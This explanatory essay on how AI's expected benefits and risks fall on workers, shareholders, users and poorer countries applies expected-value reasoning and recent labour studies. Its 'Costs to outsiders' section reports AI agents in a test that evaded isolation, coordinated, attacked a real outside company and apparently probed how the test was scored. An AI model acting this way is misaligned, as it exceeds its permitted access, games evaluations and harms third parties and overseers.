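# How the expected benefits and risks of advanced AI are distributed across social groups

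## What does it mean to ask whether AI is good for a group?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. It is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI) when it matches them and superintelligence when it far surpasses them. Such systems might speed up economic growth and medical research, and perhaps greatly lengthen human life. They might also put people out of work, concentrate power in a few hands or, at worst, kill everyone. A shareholder in an AI company, a translator, a patient with an incurable illness and a child born in 2090 have different things to gain and lose, so a gamble that is good for one of them can be bad for another.

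Two people can agree on every probability about advanced AI and still disagree about whether to build it. *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents*, a short forum post, imagines that society can switch on AGI today with a 50% chance of human extinction, or wait seventy years and face a 1% chance. If AGI does not kill everyone, it cures ageing. A 55-year-old who thinks only of himself will almost certainly die before the seventy years are up. Waiting gives him perhaps fifteen to fifty more years of ordinary life, while acting now gives him an even chance of living for millennia. Even if he would live only a thousand more years, acting now gives him 500 more years on average. Someone who accepts the same probabilities but cares about every future generation finds the gamble abhorrent, because it cuts the chance of an immense human future from 99% to 50%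 so that people now alive can benefit sooner.

One reader replied that the divide here is between people who take the distant future into account and people who don't, rather than between altruists and egoists. The reply has some merit, because a generous person who cared equally about everyone now alive, and about nobody else, would side with the 55-year-old. "Selfish" and "altruistic" are therefore too coarse, and it helps to consider the parts of the estimate separately.

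### The parts of an estimate

The expected value of a choice is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. A choice with a 90% chance of gaining 20 and a 10% chance of losing 100 has an expected value of 18 − 10 = 8.

The value in this sum is a stake, which is how much better or worse off a member of a group would be in a given outcome than in some baseline. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a world without superintelligence is not a safe baseline, because people in it would still die of disease and old age and face other dangers. He sees the choice as one between different risky paths. Measuring stakes against a world in which nobody dies makes AI look worse than it is, while assuming that medicine would otherwise stand still makes it look better than it is.

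We also need a unit for measuring stakes. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which *Health Risk and the Value of Life* describes as a single index of the quality and quantity of life. QALYs are calculated by multiplying years of life by a score for their quality, so ten years that score 0.7 come to 7 QALYs. An extra unit may not always be worth the same amount. Under diminishing marginal utility, each further unit of money or life adds less value than the one before, which is why a hundred dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Prioritarian weighting instead counts a given benefit for more when it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom illustrates the difference with a rich person who is out of cash and needs a taxi home. A hundred-dollar bill may help him as much as it would help a poor person, but a prioritarian would still prefer that the poor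 person had it.

Benefits and harms arrive at different times. The near horizon is roughly the next ten years, and the long horizon is everything after that, including the lives of people not yet born. A discount rate is the yearly rate at which later benefits and harms count for less, and the discount factor is the fraction of their weight that remains. At 3% a year, the medium rate in Bostrom's models, something that happens 54 years from now counts for about a fifth as much as it would today. He confines the rate to pure time preference, which means caring less about something simply because it comes later. The probabilities already account for the chance that a person will not live to enjoy a benefit, so including it in the discount rate too would count it twice.

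*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows how much patience matters. It models a social planner, who maximises the welfare of society as a whole, deciding whether to accept fast AI-driven growth that ends in extinction at a known date. The planner accepts only if the date is late enough. The earliest acceptable date is later if the population is more patient or more risk-averse, or if AI produces slower growth. In one calibration, with a coefficient of risk aversion that the paper treats as realistic, extinction must come no sooner than about 196 years after the AI takeover.

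The catastrophe probability is the chance that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, though definitions vary and some writers count only extinction. The risk threshold is the highest catastrophe probability at which a person or group still gains in expectation from going ahead. Forecasts of the danger estimate the catastrophe probability, not the risk threshold. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal poll with a handful of respondents, asked about the two separately. The median was 15% for the probability of doom and 1% for the lowest probability that would make developing AGI unacceptable. Thresholds vary with whose gains count. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept a higher risk.

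We must also decide whose gains and losses to include in the sum. A care weight is how much a person counts another's gain or loss relative to their own, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally). *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the public about something close to this, namely whether society should protect the welfare of six groups for their own sake. Possible future people are the hardest case. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist, or will exist anyway, count, while on the impersonal view the lives of possible future people count as well. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view for his analysis and leaves the impersonal one for later work, so his results do not show whether AI is good for all future generations.

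The impersonal view is rooted in the ordinary principle of equality. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces one strand of long-term concern about AI to this principle. If all human lives have equal value, then arguably future lives do too, and there could be far more of them. He finds it ironic that equality is the reason to object when sentencing software treats Black defendants more harshly, but also leads some people to set that injustice aside in favour of the far future. Experts who focus on near-term AI do not necessarily care less about their descendants, since some of them think the distant future is too uncertain to study. A person may thus neglect the long term because she gives future people a low care weight, applies a high discount rate, or distrusts anybody's probabilities, and each of these reasons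 calls for a different reply.

### A general formula

The parts fit into one expression. For a person g who is judging whether to go ahead with advanced AI, the verdict is

V(g) = Σ w(g, i) × p(o) × s(i, o, h) × d(h)

The sum runs over every person i whom g cares about (g included), every possible outcome o, and both horizons h. Here w is the care weight g gives to person i (1 for g's own interests), p is the probability of the outcome, s is person i's stake in that outcome on that horizon, and d is the discount factor. A group's verdict is that of its typical member, or the average over its members. If V is positive, going ahead is better in expectation than the alternative. The risk threshold is the catastrophe probability at which V equals zero.

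"Is AI good for this group?" can mean two things. V measures the group's own interest when every care weight for outsiders is set to zero. With the members' actual care weights, it measures what they have reason to favour, including their concern for others. The difference matters most for people with power over the decision. Economists call a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-makers an externality, and a decision-maker whose care weight for those people is zero leaves it out of the sum.

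Neither reading predicts what members of the group will say in a poll. Bostrom lists several reasons why people's stated preferences can differ from their narrow self-interest. People hold different beliefs about how risky AGI is or how good life after it would be, and they may care about a grandchild or about generations to come. Some want glory, profit or influence. Others misjudge their own interests, or say what they think is respectable.

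No published framework appears to score AI by group, horizon and concern for others all at once. The formula joins parts that different works use separately. Its core of probability, discount and stake is standard economics, and Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, applies that core to AI directly. In his model a person divides income between consumption now and spending that makes extinction less likely, so as to maximise

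u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

The first term is the value of present consumption c. The second is the value V of the rest of the person's life, multiplied by a discount factor β and by the chance of survival, which rises with safety spending x. To include later generations, Jones adds a term to V for the value people today place on those generations' welfare. Even in the baseline, where he sets this term to zero, he finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is worthwhile in most of the scenarios he considers. The model has one representative person and no groups, so nobody in it can gain at another's expense.

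*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) uses both care weights and a discount schedule in a mathematical model of a community that chooses between two AI agents, one that seeks approval and one that tries to minimise harm. Each member of the community has an altruism weight between 0 and 1 for harm that falls on others. The model adds up harm over several timescales, with harm on later ones counting the same or less. This discount has a different meaning from Bostrom's, because Lewis-Sandy gives distant harm less weight on the grounds that forecasts of it are less certain. The model is about which agent a community will adopt, so it doesn't assess whether AI is good for workers, patients or shareholders.

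Other work distinguishes between groups but covers only part of the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, examines how vulnerable different sectors and actors are to AI risks and how much responsibility they bear, but it doesn't cover the benefits. In *Critique my Model*, Gooen (2018) estimated the value of AGI to a selfish individual and called for a table of its value to different actors.

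The closest match in form is an informal internet forum proposal for steering AI systems. It gives a system a time parameter δ, which sets how heavily the future counts, and a moral-scope parameter w, which sets how widely concern extends. Total value is the sum of δᵗ × wᵢ × vᵢ(t) over people and times, where vᵢ(t) is how well person i fares at time t. In the proposer's example, a system with δ at 0.9 and a weight of 0.2 on distant people recommends building a hydroelectric dam because it brings cheap energy and jobs. With a higher δ and more weight on distant people, it recommends against the dam because the ecological damage to later generations outweighs those benefits. When a reader objected that uncertainty grows with the time horizon, the proposer added a confidence term, separate from δ, that shrinks as forecasts get vaguer. The proposal is meant to choose one pair of settings for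 a machine. To compare groups, both settings must vary between groups, and the outcomes need their own probabilities.

### A worker and a shareholder

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the near term AI lowers a worker's well-being by 2 units, perhaps through lower wages, and raises a shareholder's by 10. In the long term, both face the same 90% chance of gaining 20 units and 10% chance of losing 100, which is an expected gain of 8 for each.

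If long-term effects count in full, the worker's total is −2 + 8 = +6 and the shareholder's is 10 + 8 = +18. Both have reason to favor going ahead, though the shareholder has more.

If the long horizon counts for a fifth, the value of the shared gamble shrinks from 8 to 1.6. The worker's total drops to −0.4, while the shareholder's is still +11.6. The probabilities and stakes are unchanged, but the worker's near-term loss now outweighs the discounted long-term expected gain. This happens whenever the discount factor is below one quarter.

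Now suppose there are 50 workers for every shareholder, and the shareholder cares about each of them as much as about himself. Their losses come to 50 × 0.4 = 20 units, so his total becomes 11.6 − 20 = −8.4. He breaks even at a care weight of 11.6 ÷ 20 = 0.58, so he would still want to go ahead if he counted a worker's loss at half his own, but not if he counted it at two thirds.

The risk thresholds show the disagreement from another side. Hold the stakes fixed and ask how high the 10% chance of catastrophe could go before each person stopped gaining:

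| Assumptions | Worker's verdict | Worker's risk threshold | Shareholder's verdict | Shareholder's risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon counts in full, no care for others | +6 | 15% | +18 | 25% |
| Long horizon counts for a fifth, no care for others | −0.4 | 8.3% | +11.6 | 58% |
| Long horizon counts for a fifth, shareholder cares fully about 50 workers | −0.4 | 8.3% | −8.4 | 9.3% |

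Discounting lowers the worker's risk threshold and raises the shareholder's. The worker's only reason to go ahead is the long-run gains, so he tolerates less risk when they count for less. The shareholder gets his 10 units early, so discounting mainly reduces the weight he gives to the catastrophe. Short-termism therefore has no fixed effect on attitudes to AI, since it can make one person more cautious and another more reckless.

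Caring about others can also make the shareholder either more or less favourable to AI, because it moves his verdict towards theirs. In the third row, concern for the workers lowers his threshold from 58% to 9.3%, almost to their level, because there are so many of them in the sum. If the long horizon had counted in full, the same concern would have made him more favourable than before, at 18 + 50 × 6 = +318.

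### Limits of the method

The sum makes sense only if the units are comparable. Multiplying 0.4 by 50 and comparing the result with 11.6 assumes that a unit matters as much to a worker as to a shareholder. If a worker's unit really mattered twice as much, the break-even care weight would fall from 0.58 to 0.29. Money is a poor unit for this reason, though economists use it to value even lives. Jones divides the usual American policy value of $10 million per life by yearly consumption per person of $56,000, and concludes that the remaining life of an average American is worth around 180 years of consumption. This method works for one average person but is less reliable for comparing rich and poor. The programme of a summer academy on the subject, Brocher (2022), records the worry that conventional benefit-cost analysis gives too little weight to improvements for the poor and relies on self-regarding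 values.

QALYs avoid the bias towards wealth but introduce another, because they count an extra year in poor health for less than one in good health. Critics object that this discriminates against disabled people. QALYs also omit things that people care about. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader pointed out that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. The person who replied accepted that people have such preferences. The formula can include a wish for one's children to be happy through a care weight, but a wish to understand the world would need its own stake, which there is no agreed way to measure.

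Groups also overlap, since many workers own shares through a pension fund. In the example, a worker who held a twentieth of the shareholder's stake would gain 0.5 in the near term, which would raise his verdict from −0.4 to +0.1. Labels such as "workers" and "investors" are thus only a rough guide to who gains. Adding up the verdicts of groups that share members would also count some people twice, so the formula sums over people instead.

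Finally, an average can hide large losses to a few members. The worker's near-term loss of 2 might be the average of ninety workers who each gain 1 and ten who each lose 29. Most of that group would be right to welcome AI in the near term, but a few would face ruin. The remedy is to divide the group further by trade, age or income until the members of each smaller group have similar stakes.

Dividing the population into groups helps less with catastrophe. Bostrom notes that his probability of catastrophe could be read more generally as the expected fraction of the population that dies. In the example, a 10% chance that everyone loses 100 and a certainty that one person in ten loses 100 both have an expected value of +8 per person, if anyone who doesn't lose 100 gains 20. Many people who might accept the first would refuse the second. Yet as long as nobody knows who the unlucky tenth will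 be, every individual faces the same odds in both cases, so dividing the population more finely won't distinguish them. Anyone who thinks the difference matters has to appeal to something besides expected value, such as a principle about fairness or about killing some people to benefit others.

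## Who gains and who loses over the next decade?

The worker who loses 2 units in the near term and the shareholder who gains 10 are hypothetical. AI affects people in the near term through their jobs and wages, the return on what they own, cheaper or better services, and harm from systems that other people chose to build. Several of these can affect the same person. A translator, for example, may lose clients to AI, use a chatbot at home and have a pension fund that holds shares in chip makers. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so measurements of these effects cover less than four years, and any figure for 2030 or later is a projection.

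### Tasks, wages and the labour share

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo give a standard version of this account in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). A new technology takes over some tasks from people, which lowers demand for their labour. It also makes output cheaper, so customers buy more, which raises demand for labour in the tasks machines can't yet do. Over longer periods, technology also creates new tasks for people. Workers as a whole gain only if the extra sales and new tasks raise demand for labour by more than automation lowers it.

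The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, and it can fall while output rises. Suppose an economy produces 100 units using ten tasks, each of which accounts for a tenth of all spending. People do eight of the tasks and machines do two, so wages total 80. AI then takes over two more tasks and output rises to 120. Wages are now 60% of 120, or 72, so workers earn a tenth less even though output has grown by a fifth. The owners' income rises from 20 to 48. If output had risen to 150 instead, wages would have been 90, and workers would have gained despite their smaller share. When the labour share falls from s₀ to s₁, total wages rise only if output grows by more than s₀/s₁ − 1, which is one third in this example.

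AI can also help one worker and hurt another in the same office. If it drafts the contracts that a junior lawyer used to draft, she has less to do, while the partner who checks them can check more. The junior lawyer may still keep her job if cheaper contracts attract enough new clients.

### How many firms use AI

Much depends on how far AI has spread. The best regular measure in the United States is a government survey of businesses, conducted every two weeks. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8% of firms were using AI in the period ending May 3, 2026, and the rate had been between 17% and 20% since December. It was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, about 14% in retail, and 37% among firms with at least 250 employees.

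Large firms use AI more than small ones, so the share of employees who work for a firm that uses AI is higher than the share of firms that use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Individuals report even higher use. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey in which about 41% of people said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work.

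Part of the jump from 10% to 18% in the Census Bureau's figures comes from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025 the survey asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about use in any business function. On the old question, Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group reports, the rate rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% by September 2025. Firms' own forecasts of their AI use have been fairly accurate so far. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to be using AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use matched this by the end of June. The headline rates don't show how heavily each firm relies on AI, since a firm that used it once in two weeks counts the same as one that runs its customer service on it. A supplement that the Census Bureau launched in November 2025 gives more detail by asking about AI use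 in 15 business functions.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most closely watched evidence on jobs concerns early-career workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models and divides them into fifths. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11% after November 2022, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%.

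Firms hired fewer of these young people into exposed jobs but laid off few of those already in them. The rate at which young workers left such jobs fell at least as much as it did elsewhere. Base pay did not adjust in the way that employment did. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread job loss. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large change in their employment can have little effect on the total.

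The pattern fits the task-based account. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from Anthropic, which classifies conversations with its chatbot Claude as automation if the AI does a task for the user, or augmentation if it helps the user do it. Where use for automation was one standard deviation higher, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower, and the difference shrank with age. Where use for augmentation was one standard deviation higher, employment growth among workers aged 41 to 49 was about 2.4 points higher. One explanation is that AI can reproduce what is in textbooks and procedures, which is most of what new graduates offer, but does less well at what people learn from years of practice.

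It is unclear how much of the gap AI caused, and the authors call their findings descriptive. When they compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, young workers fall behind by 17.9 percentage points. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts this to 9.1 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8.0, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Controlling for graduate share makes sense because exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, so a slump in graduate hiring with some other cause would look much the same. But if AI replaces the knowledge that formal education supplies, this control also removes some of AI's real effect, so the smaller figure isn't clearly better.

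There are other reasons for caution. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, although by November 2022 their relative position was about the same as before. The gap is also wider in the ADP data than in national surveys. A summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, attributes that difference mainly to education, health care and public administration.

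### Is remote work the real cause?

The main rival explanation is remote work. Managers find it harder to train and supervise beginners from a distance, so a firm whose staff work from home has a reason to hire people who already know the job. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. When each is analysed separately, a two-standard-deviation rise in exposure to either AI or remote work predicts a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the same estimate includes both, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often no longer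 detectable.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work in their own estimates, the gap narrowed only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Remote work therefore explains a great deal in the hiring records but rather little in the payroll records. The payroll study counts young people in work, while the hiring study measures the junior share of new hires, which can fall because firms take on more experienced people. The studies also cover different countries and end at different dates, so neither result refutes the other.

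Other economists blame remote work too. Unemployment among recent graduates aged 22 to 27 was 5.6% in March 2026, up from 3.6% in March 2019 (New York Fed, 2026). In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) compared jobs that people can do remotely with jobs they can't. In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, they estimated that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24. Their best evidence is that the rise began before AI was in wide use. But their comparison stops in 2024, which limits what they can claim about the present, and the gap in the payroll data kept widening until mid-2026.

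The two causes may also work together. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a newsletter article replying to Lambert and Schindler, accepts that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. It argues that remote work broke junior jobs into separate routine tasks that a machine could then read and do. If this is right, the fall in junior hiring cannot be cleanly attributed to either cause alone.

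### Studies that find little or no effect

Some researchers find no damage. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey up to August 2026 to study the summer months, when new graduates enter the job market and their unemployment rate is nearly 2 percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. The rate did not spike in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who want a job but have stopped looking, or haven't started, raised the rate by almost 2 points but did not change the result.

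The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now manages a shop is missing from the AI-exposed jobs in the payroll data, but she isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's result makes it unlikely that new graduates have faced mass joblessness so far, but it doesn't show whether they are getting worse jobs.

The Danish studies have the strongest design because they record who uses AI instead of inferring it from job titles. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to monthly government records. They compared changes in earnings and hours between workers who had adopted chatbots and those who had not. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out effects larger than 2% on either measure, for individual workers and for whole workplaces. *Large Language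 Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, from the same project, reports that the result also holds for early-career jobs. Employers did, however, rearrange tasks and add new ones. The records end in December 2024, and most of the improvement in AI agents has come since then.

Wider comparisons show mixed results. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes research by Ando and colleagues on 110 economies, which found that online job advertisements for exposed occupations fell relative to those for other occupations after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Johnston and Makridis found that employment and total pay rose on average in exposed sectors, but fell where AI replaces workers more directly. Freelancers were affected early because clients can stop hiring them at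 short notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study in which writers' monthly earnings on an online platform fell by 5.2% within four months, and another in which demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

It has probably become harder for young Americans to get into jobs exposed to AI, and remote work is part of the reason. How much AI itself has contributed is unknown. An AI effect is more plausible for 2025 and 2026 than for 2022 and 2023, when few firms used AI for much.

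A 19% shortfall in jobs reduces the group's income by less than 19%, because most people who miss one job find another. If we assume that everyone who misses an exposed job earns 20% less elsewhere, the average loss across the group is 0.19 × 20% = 3.8%, or about $1,700 a year on a salary of $45,000. If AI caused only half of the shortfall, roughly the part of the regression gap that remains after correcting for education, the average loss is about $860 a year. In either case, the people who miss out each lose $9,000 a year.

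Experienced workers have so far gained or lost almost nothing. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 10%, in line with other jobs. One warning sign comes from California, where Hyman and colleagues, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees. Experienced workers also have the most to lose if AI takes over the judging and checking that now protects them.

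### Owners

Owners of AI firms and their suppliers have gained most visibly. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) that OpenAI's revenue was running at close to $70 billion a year. Reuters, also citing an unnamed source, put Anthropic's rate above $65 billion at the end of July 2026. Both figures are uncertain, and because these firms spend heavily on computing, high revenue doesn't mean they are profitable. The chip maker Nvidia, which publishes audited annual accounts, is profitable. Its revenue for the quarter ending July 26, 2026 was $96.2 billion, more than double that of a year earlier.

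Investors also gain when a company's value rises, whether or not it pays them anything. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March 2026, and Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that it was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A sale on those terms would give existing shareholders a paper gain of around $500 billion in half a year, which could disappear as quickly if the company doesn't earn the expected profits.

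These gains go to few people. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation held about 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Ordinary savers benefit mainly through shares in listed companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, and most savers own very few. The Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts show that the richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine tenths of all household-owned shares and mutual funds, while the poorer half hold about 1%. If AI added $1 trillion to those holdings in the same proportions, an average household in the top tenth would gain about $65,000 and one in the bottom half about $150. For most workers, gains in a pension would not make up for the loss of a career.

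### Users

Many people use chatbots for free, so revenue leaves out much of what chatbots are worth to them. Economists call the value that users get beyond what they pay consumer surplus. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated it by asking 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen payment between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each price gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value per user, $124.50 a month. Multiplying by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year. In *What is generative AI worth?*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which runs the project, has since put the total at $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier, although the value per user fell slightly after March.

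The mean gain is nearly $1,500 a year, but the typical user gains around $137, since half of the users would have given up AI for a month for about $11. The median value was $36.90 a month higher among regular users than infrequent users, $9.40 higher among men than women, and $9.10 higher among people who use AI for work than those who don't. Income made little difference. About 12% refused even the top offer of $500, and the calculation stops at that amount, so it may understate the total.

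The estimate could also be too high. The offers were hypothetical, and people often answer differently when real money is involved. Each person was asked about giving up AI while everyone else kept it. A student or an office worker might demand a large sum because classmates or colleagues would get ahead, and that part of the value would disappear if nobody had AI. The authors acknowledge that the figure also leaves out harms, such as lost skills and compulsive use.

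They conclude that users get most of the benefit, because $172 billion is about twelve times the $14.2 billion they use for the firms' worldwide consumer revenue. That comparison is out of date, because the $14.2 billion is a forecast from July 2025 and the reported revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic alone now come to about $135 billion a year. Much of this revenue comes from businesses and from outside the United States, so American users probably still gain more than the firms earn from them, but by much less than a factor of twelve.

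It is unclear whether a young office worker should expect a net gain or loss from AI, because the two are close in size. The expected loss of $860 to $1,700 a year is several times the median user's gain, but the lower figure is below the average gain. A worker who uses AI every day and gets the job she wanted is ahead, while one who uses it occasionally and didn't get the job is far behind.

### Women, men and poorer countries

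Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen note that women in the United States are more exposed to AI on average than men. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, finds the same worldwide. In its paper *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025), Gmyrek and colleagues put 4.7% of women's jobs and 2.4% of men's in the most exposed category. In high-income countries the figures are 9.6% and 3.5%, largely because women do most clerical work there. These figures estimate what AI could do to jobs and don't measure how many women have lost theirs.

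Poor countries have less to lose from office automation because fewer of their people work in offices. The same ILO study finds some exposure to generative AI in 34% of jobs in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones. In *Gen-AI* (2024), Cazzaniga and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used a broader definition of AI and put exposure at 60% in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. They expect about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies to benefit from AI. Low exposure therefore means missing some of the gains as well as some of the losses, and poor internet access and a shortage of trained staff make the remaining gains harder to get.

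UNCTAD, the UN trade and development agency, is concerned about where the profits from AI will go. Its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* projects that the world market for AI will grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033, and finds that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, carry out 40% of business research and development. UNCTAD also warns that automation could weaken many poor countries' main advantage, cheap labour. A call centre in Manila competes with American staff on wages, and an AI system might undercut both. On the other hand, a free chatbot that gives decent medical or legal advice is worth more where doctors and lawyers are scarce. Researchers have measured little of either effect so far.

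### Costs to outsiders

Some harms from AI fall on people who neither use it nor decide how to develop it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, could attack computer systems. From July 11 to 13, the agents attacked and broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

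METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation in August. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI ran the test to learn what its models could do, but the break-in harmed a company that had no part in that decision. This harm is an externality, and the figures for wages, revenue and consumer surplus don't include it. The attack is well documented, but a single case gives no basis for estimating what such accidents will cost over ten years.

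### The near-term stakes compared

The confidence ratings in this table are judgements about the evidence. The dollar loss for young workers assumes a pay cut of a fifth and a salary of $45,000.

| Group | Sign of the near-term stake | Rough size | Confidence | Measured or projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young office workers | Probably negative for those seeking exposed jobs | Employment 19% below less-exposed peers; perhaps $860 to $1,700 a year on average before gains as users, and far more for those who miss out | Moderate that the gap is real, low that AI is the main cause | Employment gap measured in the US to June 2026; income loss is illustrative |
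| Experienced workers | Near zero so far, perhaps slightly positive | No employment gap comparable to that of the young | Moderate for the present, low for the 2030s | Measured in the US to June 2026 |
| Shareholders | Positive | Hundreds of billions of dollars in total, mostly for the richest tenth of households | High for gains so far, low on whether they last | Nvidia's revenue measured; OpenAI's latest valuation reported but not settled |
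| Users | Positive | About $11 a month for the median American user, $124.50 on average | High on the sign, low on the size | Estimated from hypothetical offers in March 2026 |
| People in poor countries | Unclear | 11% to 26% of jobs exposed, against 34% to 60% in rich countries | Low | Exposure estimated; gains and losses projected |

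## How is the long-run gamble estimated for one self-interested person?

In the near term, AI might raise or lower a young office worker's income by about a thousand dollars a year, but in the long run it might kill her or let her live for centuries. Estimates of this long-run gamble are measured in years of life instead of dollars. They rest on assumptions because nobody has data on life after superintelligence. The simplest estimates are for a purely self-interested person, who gives no weight to anyone else's welfare.

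### Gooen's estimate

In *Critique my Model*, Gooen estimated how many quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a completely selfish person could expect from futures in which AGI arrives. His 2018 model uses ranges instead of single numbers, and its 90% confidence interval is about −300 to 1,600 QALYs. The lower end is negative because some futures could be worse for the person than death. Gooen thought these futures were less likely and less extreme than the good ones, and suspected his interval was too narrow.

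This result doesn't yet show whether AGI would be good or bad for the person, because the model covers only futures in which a single AGI dominates the world and doesn't subtract the QALYs the person would have had otherwise.

Several conditions must also hold for the person to benefit. The AGI has to preserve humans, she has to live long enough to see it, and whoever controls it has to keep her alive indefinitely. If each condition had an independent 50% chance of being met, her chance of benefiting would be one in eight. Gooen used a single probability for all of them, and he thought this estimate most needed more work.

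The discount rate mattered far more than Gooen had expected. He used hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of future years falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly. The rate would have to be below 10⁻¹³ to change the result by less than 20%. If that is a yearly rate, the model must allow for lives of trillions of years, because so small a rate would barely affect shorter ones. Even very slight impatience therefore removes much of the estimated benefit. Gooen later noted that changes suggested by commenters had made the model and its conclusions somewhat outdated, so its structure is more useful than its numbers.

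### Now or never

Bostrom starts from a choice between launching superintelligence immediately, which risks catastrophe (AI killing everyone), and never launching it. He assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence, which is roughly the gap between world life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant risk, life expectancy is 1 ÷ 0.0007, or around 1,400 years.

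If the catastrophe probability is x, launching now gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is better than 40 years when

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

So the risk threshold is 97%, but it depends heavily on how much life the person stands to gain. If success extended the person's remaining life from 40 years to only 60, perhaps because ageing proved incurable, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

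The general rule also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after AGI, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching now raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If life after AGI were twice as good, the 33% threshold would double to 67%, but the 97% threshold would rise only to 98.6% because it can't exceed 100%.

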